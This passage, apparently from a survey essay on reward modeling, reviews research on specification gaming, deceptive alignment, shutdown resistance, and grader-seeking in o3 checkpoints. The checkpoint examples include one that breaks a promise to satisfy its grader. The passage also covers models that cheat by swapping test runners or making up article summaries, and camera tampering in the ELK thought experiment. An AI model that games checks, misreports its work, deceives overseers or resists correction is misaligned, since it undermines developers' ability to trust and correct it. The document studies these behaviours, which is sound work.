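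Specification gaming can also arise from selection alone, even if the policy isn't pursuing the score. The models that moved back and forth over one arrow in the boat race didn't have to know that a score existed. Once that movement had earned points, the update made it more common. A policy that does pursue the score may find exploits faster and in unfamiliar situations.

Edge instantiation can be grouped with Goodhart effects when random variation can produce the extreme option, as it did with "Thought process:". But no policy will fill a solar system with smiley faces by accident and then receive a reward for it. An extreme outcome that takes a long series of unusual steps requires a system that can foresee it and works toward it.

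An agent can learn some kinds of reward tampering by ordinary trial and error, as one did in a small world where Farquhar and colleagues let it block a camera with a box. Seizing a reward channel from people who are trying to protect it is much harder to learn this way. If it takes 20 unusual steps, each with a 10% chance of happening at random, and earns nothing until the last, a policy will complete the sequence on average once in 10^20 attempts. A system that did it would almost certainly have planned it, but it wouldn't have to value reward. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope points out that an AI might want control of its reward button just to stop people from using it to change the AI's values.

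To resist shutdown, a system mostly needs a lasting goal, and almost any goal will do. Training can produce a weak form of resistance without such a goal. If people sometimes switch off a robot when it passes near them, ending its reward, training will favor routes that avoid people. That habit could be a nuisance, but it wouldn't lead the robot to copy itself to another computer if it learned of a plan to shut it down.

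Hubinger and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for a system that behaves well during training so that its developers won't change it. Such a system must have a goal that extends beyond training. Turner's argument does little to rule this out, because the goal could be anything the system picked up while learning to score well. If he is right that policies usually don't pursue reward, developers can't work out what a policy does pursue from its reward function.

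Turner concluded that researchers should stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximize and instead ask how a given reward will shape the agent's internal workings. This advice is useful for risks that come from the policy's own aims, such as resisting shutdown or seizing the reward channel. It is less helpful for Goodhart effects and specification gaming. For example, a judge that accepts "Thought process:" as a correct answer will teach a policy to write it, even if the policy never reasons about what the judge will accept.

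## What do experiments show about whether models pursue reward?

Experiments show that reinforcement learning can make a model's behavior depend more on what it predicts its grader will reward. They don't show that any model pursues reward for its own sake, and nobody has found a single quantity that language models reliably try to maximize. This is hard to test because a model trying to complete the task and a model trying to get the grader's approval act alike as long as the grader rewards doing the task properly.

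Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Aiming for the coin and aiming for the end would both have earned full reward in training, as in Hubinger and colleagues' example of the maze with red doors. Placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to have this effect.

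An agent's score alone can be misleading evidence of what it pursues. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%. The trained agent may have done better because it was better at staying alive, rather than because it sometimes looked for the coin.

Doing the same with a grader is harder. If researchers tell a language model that its grader rewards something unusual, the model may conclude that this is a test and that the real grader rewards ignoring the claim. It then behaves well to win approval, which is the motive the test was meant to detect. Some models do act on such claims. In an example from OpenAI's blog post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked a model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers,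 and the model answered 4.

### Teaching two copies of a model opposite beliefs

In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, published a way to measure reward-seeking without having to mention the grader in the prompt. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) change what a model believes about its grader before the test begins. They train the model further on thousands of invented news articles, academic papers and meeting transcripts, all written as if some false claim were true. The documents describe what the grader and other parties prefer, but never how a model responds, so the model can't copy the behavior from them.

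According to Højmark and colleagues, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) had similarly used invented documents to teach a model what reward models prefer, and the model then behaved accordingly. The experiment shows that such beliefs can guide a model's behavior, but not whether ordinary training produces a tendency to please reward models, because the researchers built that tendency in deliberately.

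Changing one of a model's beliefs isn't enough to detect reward-seeking. Python programmers can build a list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with a longer for-loop. Suppose a model learns that its grader rewards comprehensions and starts writing more of them. It may want the grader's approval, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. This kind of inference occurred in early trials. One model, which researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favored comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and switched to comprehensions.

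The researchers therefore put the grader in conflict with someone else. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. The difference between them is the grader gap:

grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader rewards them − share of comprehensions when users prefer them

If the two copies use comprehensions in 70% and 30% of their programs, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. The gap would be negative if the model's programs followed users' preferences instead, and zero if neither party's preferences affected them.

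Percentage-point differences understate the effect on habits a model already shows almost every time, since a model that uses comprehensions 95% of the time can increase its use by at most five points. For their averages, Højmark and colleagues therefore convert each share p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting. A rise from 95% to 99% then counts as 1.65, about the same as a rise from 30% to 70% (1.69).

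### What happened during o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three coding style choices that don't affect whether a program works, such as single or double quotation marks. They also set four parties against one another in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. This required 36 separately trained copies of each checkpoint.

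Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew from early to late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clearest on short Python problems and on a test about breaking promises, while two other tests gave mixed results. Højmark and colleagues found that none of the explanations they examined adequately accounted for the growth. These included the possibility that later checkpoints just absorb the documents better, which would magnify any preference they already had.

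Quotation marks are harmless, so the team also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can finish its work only by using it. The documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, or the other way around. The early and late checkpoints broke their promise at these rates:

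| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before reading the documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty led it to keep its promise, even though the documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty. In a second test, the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator. The gap between the two sets of documents was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

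In one transcript, which the researchers selected as a striking example, the late checkpoint notes that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasons that the grader runs unit tests that will fail unless it finishes the task, and decides to make the promise and break it.

### Does the method measure what it should?

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the largest gaps always favored the party each version was trained to please. On the three other tests, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers blame their training of that version, not the method. This explanation is convenient for them, but the version did side with users more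 than the original model had.

A more independent check used two models supplied by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Both had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On short Python problems, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more strongly than Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so narrow habits such as editing test files can't easily explain the larger gaps.

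The main evidence about training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The o3 checkpoints also lacked the safety training that released products get, although the ordinary gpt-oss-120b, a released model, already favored the grader. The researchers had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a gap near zero on a new model could simply mean that the documents had failed to instill the beliefs.

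*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives a reason to take this objection seriously. The study used invented documents to teach models that exploiting a reward is compatible with being a well-aligned assistant. The models defended this belief in debates, but they still became misaligned in other ways once they had learned to exploit rewards. Apparently, a model can state an implanted belief without acting on it. This would usually make the grader gap too small, because two copies that ignore their new beliefs behave alike. It therefore casts more doubt on a finding of no reward-seeking than on a gap of 78 points.

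Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that doesn't depend on invented documents, from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's researchers found an internal representation of the grader in the model. When they suppressed that representation, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

### What would a reward-seeking model want?

The grader gap shows whose preferences a model follows, but not why. A model may value approval for its own sake, or it may seek approval so that developers won't retrain it and it can later pursue something else. Højmark and colleagues count both motives as reward-seeking and acknowledge that their method can't distinguish between them.

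Training may not distinguish reward-seeking from related goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay by Alex Mallen, argues that several such goals are about as plausible as reward-seeking. Reward helps a pattern of behavior survive training, and a model could pursue any step in that causal chain. It might aim for a high reward over the whole episode. It might aim only for the return on its current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow, usually with less weight on later ones. Or it might aim for influence over what the deployed model does, and seek reward only when that helps.

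Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode, so the return on every action equals the reward for the episode (ignoring any discount on later rewards). During training, a model that cares only about the return on its current action therefore behaves the same as one that cares about the episode's reward. The difference could matter a great deal later, because the first model would find it nearly impossible to seize power with a single action. Mallen notes that MONA, which gives separate approval for each step, favors this narrower goal.

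He also describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own reward inside an isolated container. A model that wants reward now should accept if it believes the offer, and set the reward to its maximum, while one that wants influence should refuse because developers might not deploy a model that accepts. Developers who keep training until no model accepts could therefore end up with one that wants influence, or one that has learned to distrust such offers. These arguments assume idealized models, and Mallen expects real ones to have mixed motives. A large grader gap is consistent with all of these goals, since a model that wants influence also has reason to please its grader during training.

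### Does learning to cheat lead to other misconduct?

In Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave models knowledge of possible exploits and trained them in coding environments that Anthropic used for its real products. Models that discovered the exploits went on to misbehave in unrelated settings, according to the summary in Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). The misconduct included sabotage, cooperation with malicious users, and pretending to share their developers' aims.

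Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models. Their models learned to cheat consistently but only sometimes became misaligned in other ways.

A third group, Yudelson and Ivanov, found almost no spread. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, they trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of coding tasks with loopholes. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research supervised the work, and these may be the same models that Redwood supplied to Højmark's team. The models found the exploits through reinforcement learning alone, without being told about any. For one set of tasks, the researchers wrote tests that were meant to withstand any single trick, but gpt-oss-120b learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. It often wrote "let's cheat" before trying this sort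 of trick.

Both models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks. But they showed almost no misconduct on six tests that MacDiarmid's team had used to detect sabotage and similar behavior, except on one test that Kimi K2.5 had sometimes failed before training. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke such misconduct by adding a prompt that called cheating profoundly unsafe and forbade it. The prompt reduced cheating only briefly, and the models still showed no other misconduct.

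It isn't clear why the results differ. Anthropic's models may have learned from documents about exploits to see cheating as part of a bad character, though Anthropic also found the effect when it used prompts instead of documents. The variety of exploits might have taught Yudelson and Ivanov's models many separate tricks rather than a general identity as a cheater. Yudelson and Ivanov also acknowledge that their training may have been too weak. One reader of their post recalled several unpublished attempts that failed to produce wider misalignment, so the published studies may make such misalignment look more common than it is.

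Wider misconduct would not by itself show that a model is pursuing reward, because a model that pursued only reward would have no reason to commit sabotage that earned none. MacDiarmid's result looks more like a change in the model's general character, which is probably easier to prevent than a drive for reward would be. In both his study and *Shallow Beliefs*, when the training prompt presented exploits as acceptable, the models still exploited their rewards but no longer had to defy anyone to do it, and the wider misconduct shrank.

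Yudelson and Ivanov doubt that their own models learned a general drive for reward. In new settings, the models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped, or never looked for the file that computed their score. This seems to conflict with the 86-point gap that Højmark's team measured for a model of the same kind. The two results could both hold if models defer to a grader when that is easy, as with its known preferences about quotation marks or loops, but don't put in the effort and persistence needed to find a new exploit.

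### Do models have a stable utility function?

A model that doesn't maximize reward might still maximize something else. In *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Center for AI Safety and two universities looked for such a quantity by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers then used each model's choices to fit a utility to each outcome, much as developers use human comparisons to fit a reward model.

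They represent each outcome x by a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and estimate the probability of choosing x over y as:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If one outcome's mean utility is 1 higher than the other's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose that outcome 84% of the time.

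Larger models fitted this description better. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the gambles' expected utilities. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

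Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models and increasingly guide their decisions. Their evidence that the values guide decisions is weaker. They asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) later tested whether these utilities motivate models, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first confirmed that seven newer models had consistent preferences. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The researchers promised them that if a piece won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving lives in a particular country. In each pair of prompts, one outcome came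 from the top third of that model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. Judges who couldn't see the promises preferred the work written for the favored outcome 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%.

The models could have done better work, because judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the prompt simply urged them to try hard. The models also responded to some promised consequences. Work that would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman therefore have good evidence that a model can rank outcomes consistently without that ranking acting as an incentive. They tested only writing quality, so a ranking could still influence which action a model chooses.

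Other studies do find preferences in models' choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models choose between tasks and then carry them out. The models avoided tedious work and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences, many of which the researchers couldn't trace to training objectives. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred preferences from choices between actions with uncertain results. The inferred preferences predicted later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did.

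A model can have stable preferences that don't fit on one scale. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that several rankings account for a model's choices better than one. A model that must answer A or B can't express indifference, so *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer "equal" or "depends" when they face a moral dilemma.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, applied a stricter test. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, it should also estimate that they would pay $10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. The models' answers were too inconsistent in this sense for a single utility function to summarize them faithfully. But the models were estimating another person's preferences, so the experiment didn't test whether a model has a utility function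 of its own.

### How well does Turner's position hold up?

These experiments don't refute Turner's claim that training won't generally produce agents that value reward above all else, but they make it less reassuring. The o3 results show that training can strengthen a model's tendency to follow its grader even when its developers want something else. This supports Christiano's reply to Turner that a policy can often earn more by predicting what the grader will reward. It also fits Turner's later view that language models are more prone to this than he first thought.

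Turner predicted that models wouldn't both choose reward over the task in varied settings and try to influence the reward signal. The late o3 checkpoint comes close to the first part, because it gave up finishing the task in most trials when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. But the promise test is only one setting, and its documents may have encouraged honesty in other ways. The checkpoint also had no need to interfere with the grader. Yudelson and Ivanov's models did interfere with their tests, but only after training on tasks designed to have loopholes, and they often missed easy opportunities elsewhere.

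The preference studies, if anything, support Turner's view. It is unlikely that any grader rewarded GPT-4o for valuing lives differently by nationality, or other models for avoiding tedious work. These preferences look like by-products of training, which Turner expects reinforcement to produce. This gives developers little reassurance, because a model can have values nobody chose and still do whatever it predicts the grader will reward.

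## Has the problem of specifying goals become a problem of checking them?

The problem of specifying goals has largely become a problem of checking them. Developers can train a model to summarize without first writing down what makes a summary good, but people have to judge the summaries, and someone should check whether the reward model learned what those judges meant. Developers have to check outputs, which can be wrong in ways that raters miss, and reward models, which can fail on answers nobody has rated. They also have to check the policy, which can score well in training for the wrong reason, as the CoinRun agents did. Written goals have partly returned, because developers now train on tests and lists of criteria that people write.

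### Is it easier to judge work than to do it?

Leike and colleagues based their research program in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* on the assumption that evaluating work is often easier than producing it. For example, a computer may need an extremely long time to find a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku, which takes many attempts to solve but almost no effort to check.

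If judging a result is easier than producing it, people can train systems to do things they can't do themselves. Leike and colleagues admit that this assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer means working it out. They argue that judging becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation.

Some work is still too hard for people to judge alone, such as machine code or a plan to introduce a new gene into an ecosystem. Recursive reward modeling is a proposal to train assistants that help people judge such work. People first train an assistant on a task they can judge. That assistant then helps them judge a second system on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. To train a system that runs experiments and writes research papers, for instance, people would first train assistants to check whether the experiments were sound and whether the paper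 reports them accurately.

The researchers compare this with statements in logic. A person judging alone can recognize a good plan x if one exists, which corresponds to ∃x φ(x). With an assistant that looks for objections y, the person can handle statements of the form

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

which means that some plan x survives every objection y. Each further assistant adds another layer of "there is" or "for every". Mathematicians can write nearly every formal statement they care about with a finite number of such layers, so Leike and colleagues think the method could cover a very wide range of tasks.

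The method needs a complete list of things to check, because training may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. Leike and colleagues also leave open whether errors build up from one assistant to the next. Suppose the first assistant misses 2% of serious flaws. If each new assistant misses 1.5 times as many as the last, the sixth misses about 15%. If each instead misses half of the flaws the previous one missed, plus another 1% of all serious flaws, the rate stays at 2%.

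### When is checking harder?

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that checking a solution isn't generally easier than producing one. The intuition that it is comes from problems like the round trip, which belong to NP, a class defined roughly as the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Examples from this class therefore can't show that checking is usually easy. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. One line of code is enough, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop.

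One reply is that the person who orders the work can reject anything that is hard to check. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches high, a 12-inch pile is easy to make and check. You need precise instruments only if someone brings you a pile that is barely over six inches, and then you can ask for a taller one.

Wentworth answered that this fails when someone is trying to get bad work past you, because they will look for work that seems obviously fine. He added that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake.

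His critic thought that a reasonable chance of catching problems is enough to delegate work to AI, especially if AI systems help with the search. It is hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm one that somebody has pointed out. Leike makes the same argument in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* about a language model that writes an entire code base. People miss many bugs, but if another model flags a possible bug, they can judge fairly easily whether it is real.

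One example is enough to confirm a bug, but showing that no bugs remain means considering every input. A helper that finds bugs therefore improves a program without proving it safe. Developers can tolerate some undetected mistakes in most chatbot answers, so Leike's assumption seems good enough there. Wentworth's objection is much stronger where a single hidden fault could be disastrous, because optimizing for approval favors whatever faults the checkers miss.

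### Can people still judge a model trained for their approval?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Leike and colleagues expected judging to be easier for questions like this, with two possible answers and an explanation. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

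The researchers trained one question-answering policy against a reward model fitted to human judgments of similar arguments. They trained another against a reward model fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so they gave the programming policy a reward of 1 if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because participants in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

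Wen and colleagues knew the correct answers, so they could measure people's mistakes before and after RLHF:

| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Wrong judgments | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
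| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward model, people's judgments became less accurate than a coin toss. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the increase.

The trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Their incorrect programs were harder to read but often passed every test the participants wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's passed 58.3%. But participants noticed more easily that the original model's program was wrong, because it failed the first test they tried.

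When Wen and colleagues trained a policy directly on correctness, its answers improved and its mistakes misled people far less often. So the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, seem to be responsible.

The deadlines and the small size of the models limit what we can conclude. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so participants with three minutes could check only parts of them. The models had seven billion parameters each. The study tested only hurried, unaided judgment, and people with more time or AI assistance might do much better. But Wen and colleagues point out that much of the feedback used to train and compare chatbots comes from anonymous users who may spend only a minute on it.

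### What if the evidence itself is false?

More time doesn't help if everything a judge can see is misleading. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault whose machinery is too complicated for the owners to operate. One model predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each possible sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and a search program picks the actions with the best predicted rating.

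The chosen actions might stop a thief. They might also replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, since both would produce an equally reassuring video. The owners could add more cameras, but a sufficiently capable system might fool those too.

Christiano and colleagues reason that to predict what a tampered camera will show, the prediction model must somehow represent the tampering. They would like to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that uses this information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and at least two very different reporters would do well on those cases:

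- A *direct translator* converts what the prediction model represents into terms that people understand.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the video and the actions would believe.

If people label every training case correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training. They disagree only when people are misled by the evidence, in which case the human simulator repeats the mistake people would make. Labeling errors make the problem worse. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 cases, a perfect human simulator matches every label while the direct translator disagrees with 50, so training favors the human simulator.

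This doesn't show that training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they can describe one plausible situation where it fails. They also find it plausible that a network would more naturally learn the direct translator.

Developers could avoid the problem by not building systems that choose plans for their predicted results even when people can't understand the plans. MONA takes a similar approach by rewarding only steps that an overseer approves of in advance. Christiano and colleagues worry that the riskier systems may be so effective that somebody will build them anyway.

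### Can developers test the reward model itself?

Developers can test a reward model by having it score answers whose quality they already know. *RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used benchmark of this kind. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the best reward models, higher scores on RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF.

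*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark with 1,865 prompts. On most of them, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The best model tested averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Another set of prompts has many equally good answers. If the prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, the reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally and every wrong answer lower.

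The team then used each of 113 reward models to select the best of 16 answers on tasks in mathematics, programming and other subjects. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results, accounting for about three quarters of the variation.

The benchmark was much less informative for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training, and around 60 after training with any suitable reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark. The benchmark could identify poor reward models but couldn't rank the decent ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models often gave little or no improvement because they had a different base model from the policy's.

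The contrast makes sense because only reinforcement learning changes which answers the policy gives. A benchmark with a fixed set of answers can miss the errors that matter afterwards, just as a low training error can hide a large loss of quality. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good RLHF but not sufficient.

### What remains to check in the policy?

Leike and colleagues saw an advantage in learning the objective separately from the behavior, because developers can then tell which of the two went wrong. If a policy earns high scores for bad work, the reward model is at fault. If the reward model scores work correctly but the policy still earns low scores, the fault is in the policy's training.

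They also wrote that if we understand the reward function, we know what the agent is optimizing for. This is too optimistic for current systems. Nobody can work out a goal by inspecting a reward model's parameters, and if Turner is right, the policy may pursue something other than the reward. Developers therefore have to test the policy in new situations or examine its internal workings.

Examining models' internals has had mixed success. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues developed a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. It detected almost perfectly when a model deliberately trained to write flawed code was doing so. Wen and colleagues tried an improved version on the incorrect programs from their own RLHF model, and it did little better than guessing. A method that detects planted misbehavior may therefore miss misbehavior that arises from ordinary training.

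### The return of written objectives

Developers have gone back to writing objectives by hand for tasks that a program can check. A unit test, for instance, is a small written objective that specifies what a program should output for a particular input. Unit tests are attractive for reinforcement learning because they take little compute to run and a confident tone doesn't affect their results.

For work that no program can check, developers write rubrics. A rubric for medical advice might give points for naming a drug's main side effect and for saying when to see a doctor. A language model then checks which criteria an answer meets. A constitution is broader. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers using a list of general principles, and its choices become training data for a reward model.

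Rubrics and constitutions combine a written objective with a learned judge, so either part can fail. A medical rubric might not mention dosage, or the judge might credit an answer for listing a side effect that the drug doesn't have. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it sorts rubric failures on RewardBench 2, with a separate category for failures the rubric didn't cause.

In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that human feedback, AI feedback and verifiable rewards share a weakness. Each reduces a complicated goal to a simple score, so good and bad work can receive the same reward. For example, people want the solution to a mathematics problem to have valid reasoning as well as a correct answer. A program that checks only the final answer does so accurately, but it gives full marks to both a valid proof and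 a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

Written checks can also be wrong. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models programming problems in which one test had an incorrect expected output. A model had three attempts and saw the expected and actual outputs after each. It could submit a correct program and fail that test, submit an incorrect program that passed every test, or decline to submit. In another of their eight settings, a model had to complete a series of tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty, and the checking program looked only for an answer in the right format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read that program and then made up a summary of an article it had never seen.

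Every leading model tested exploited the checks at least occasionally in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least often. Telling models not to exploit a particular weakness substantially reduced the behavior but didn't eliminate it.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Training raised the overall rate of exploitation by 32% to 170%, depending on the pair. The average increase was 43% in settings without coding and 301% in settings with it. For all four pairs, the training used verifiable rewards on mathematics and code, so the models may have learned to exploit such checks. But some of the original models were too weak to get far enough in the harder settings to cheat, so part of the increase probably reflects greater ability.

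The researchers planted these flaws, so their results show how models respond to bad checks but don't measure how common bad checks are. Writing a complete check can be very difficult. Programmers seldom prove their code correct, partly because stating exactly what a program should do can be about as hard as writing the program. This is the old problem of specifying a utility function, on a much smaller scale.

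### What did developers gain from the trade?

The main gain from learned reward models is that developers can train systems on goals nobody knows how to write down, then look for mistakes by sampling. A developer who wonders how a reward model would treat rude but accurate answers can write a hundred of them and look at the scores. Barnett's argument about GPT-4 relied on a similar ability.

Sampling catches common mistakes well but often misses rare ones. If a policy does something harmful in one of every 10,000 answers, developers need to check about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, assuming they recognize it. If they accept 70% of the harmful answers, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers in one of Wen's experiments, they need to check about 100,000. And if the policy behaves badly only on inputs it classifies as not being tests, a larger sample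 of test answers won't help.

A written objective is easier to inspect than a reward model, although a reader can still miss what its author left out. Anyone who reads "score = amount of water in the cauldron" can ask what happens when the cauldron is full. A programmer who notices a wrong expected output in a test can correct that line in a minute. A reward model has no such line to correct, so developers have to collect more comparisons, retrain the model and test it again, without knowing which other judgments the new data has changed.
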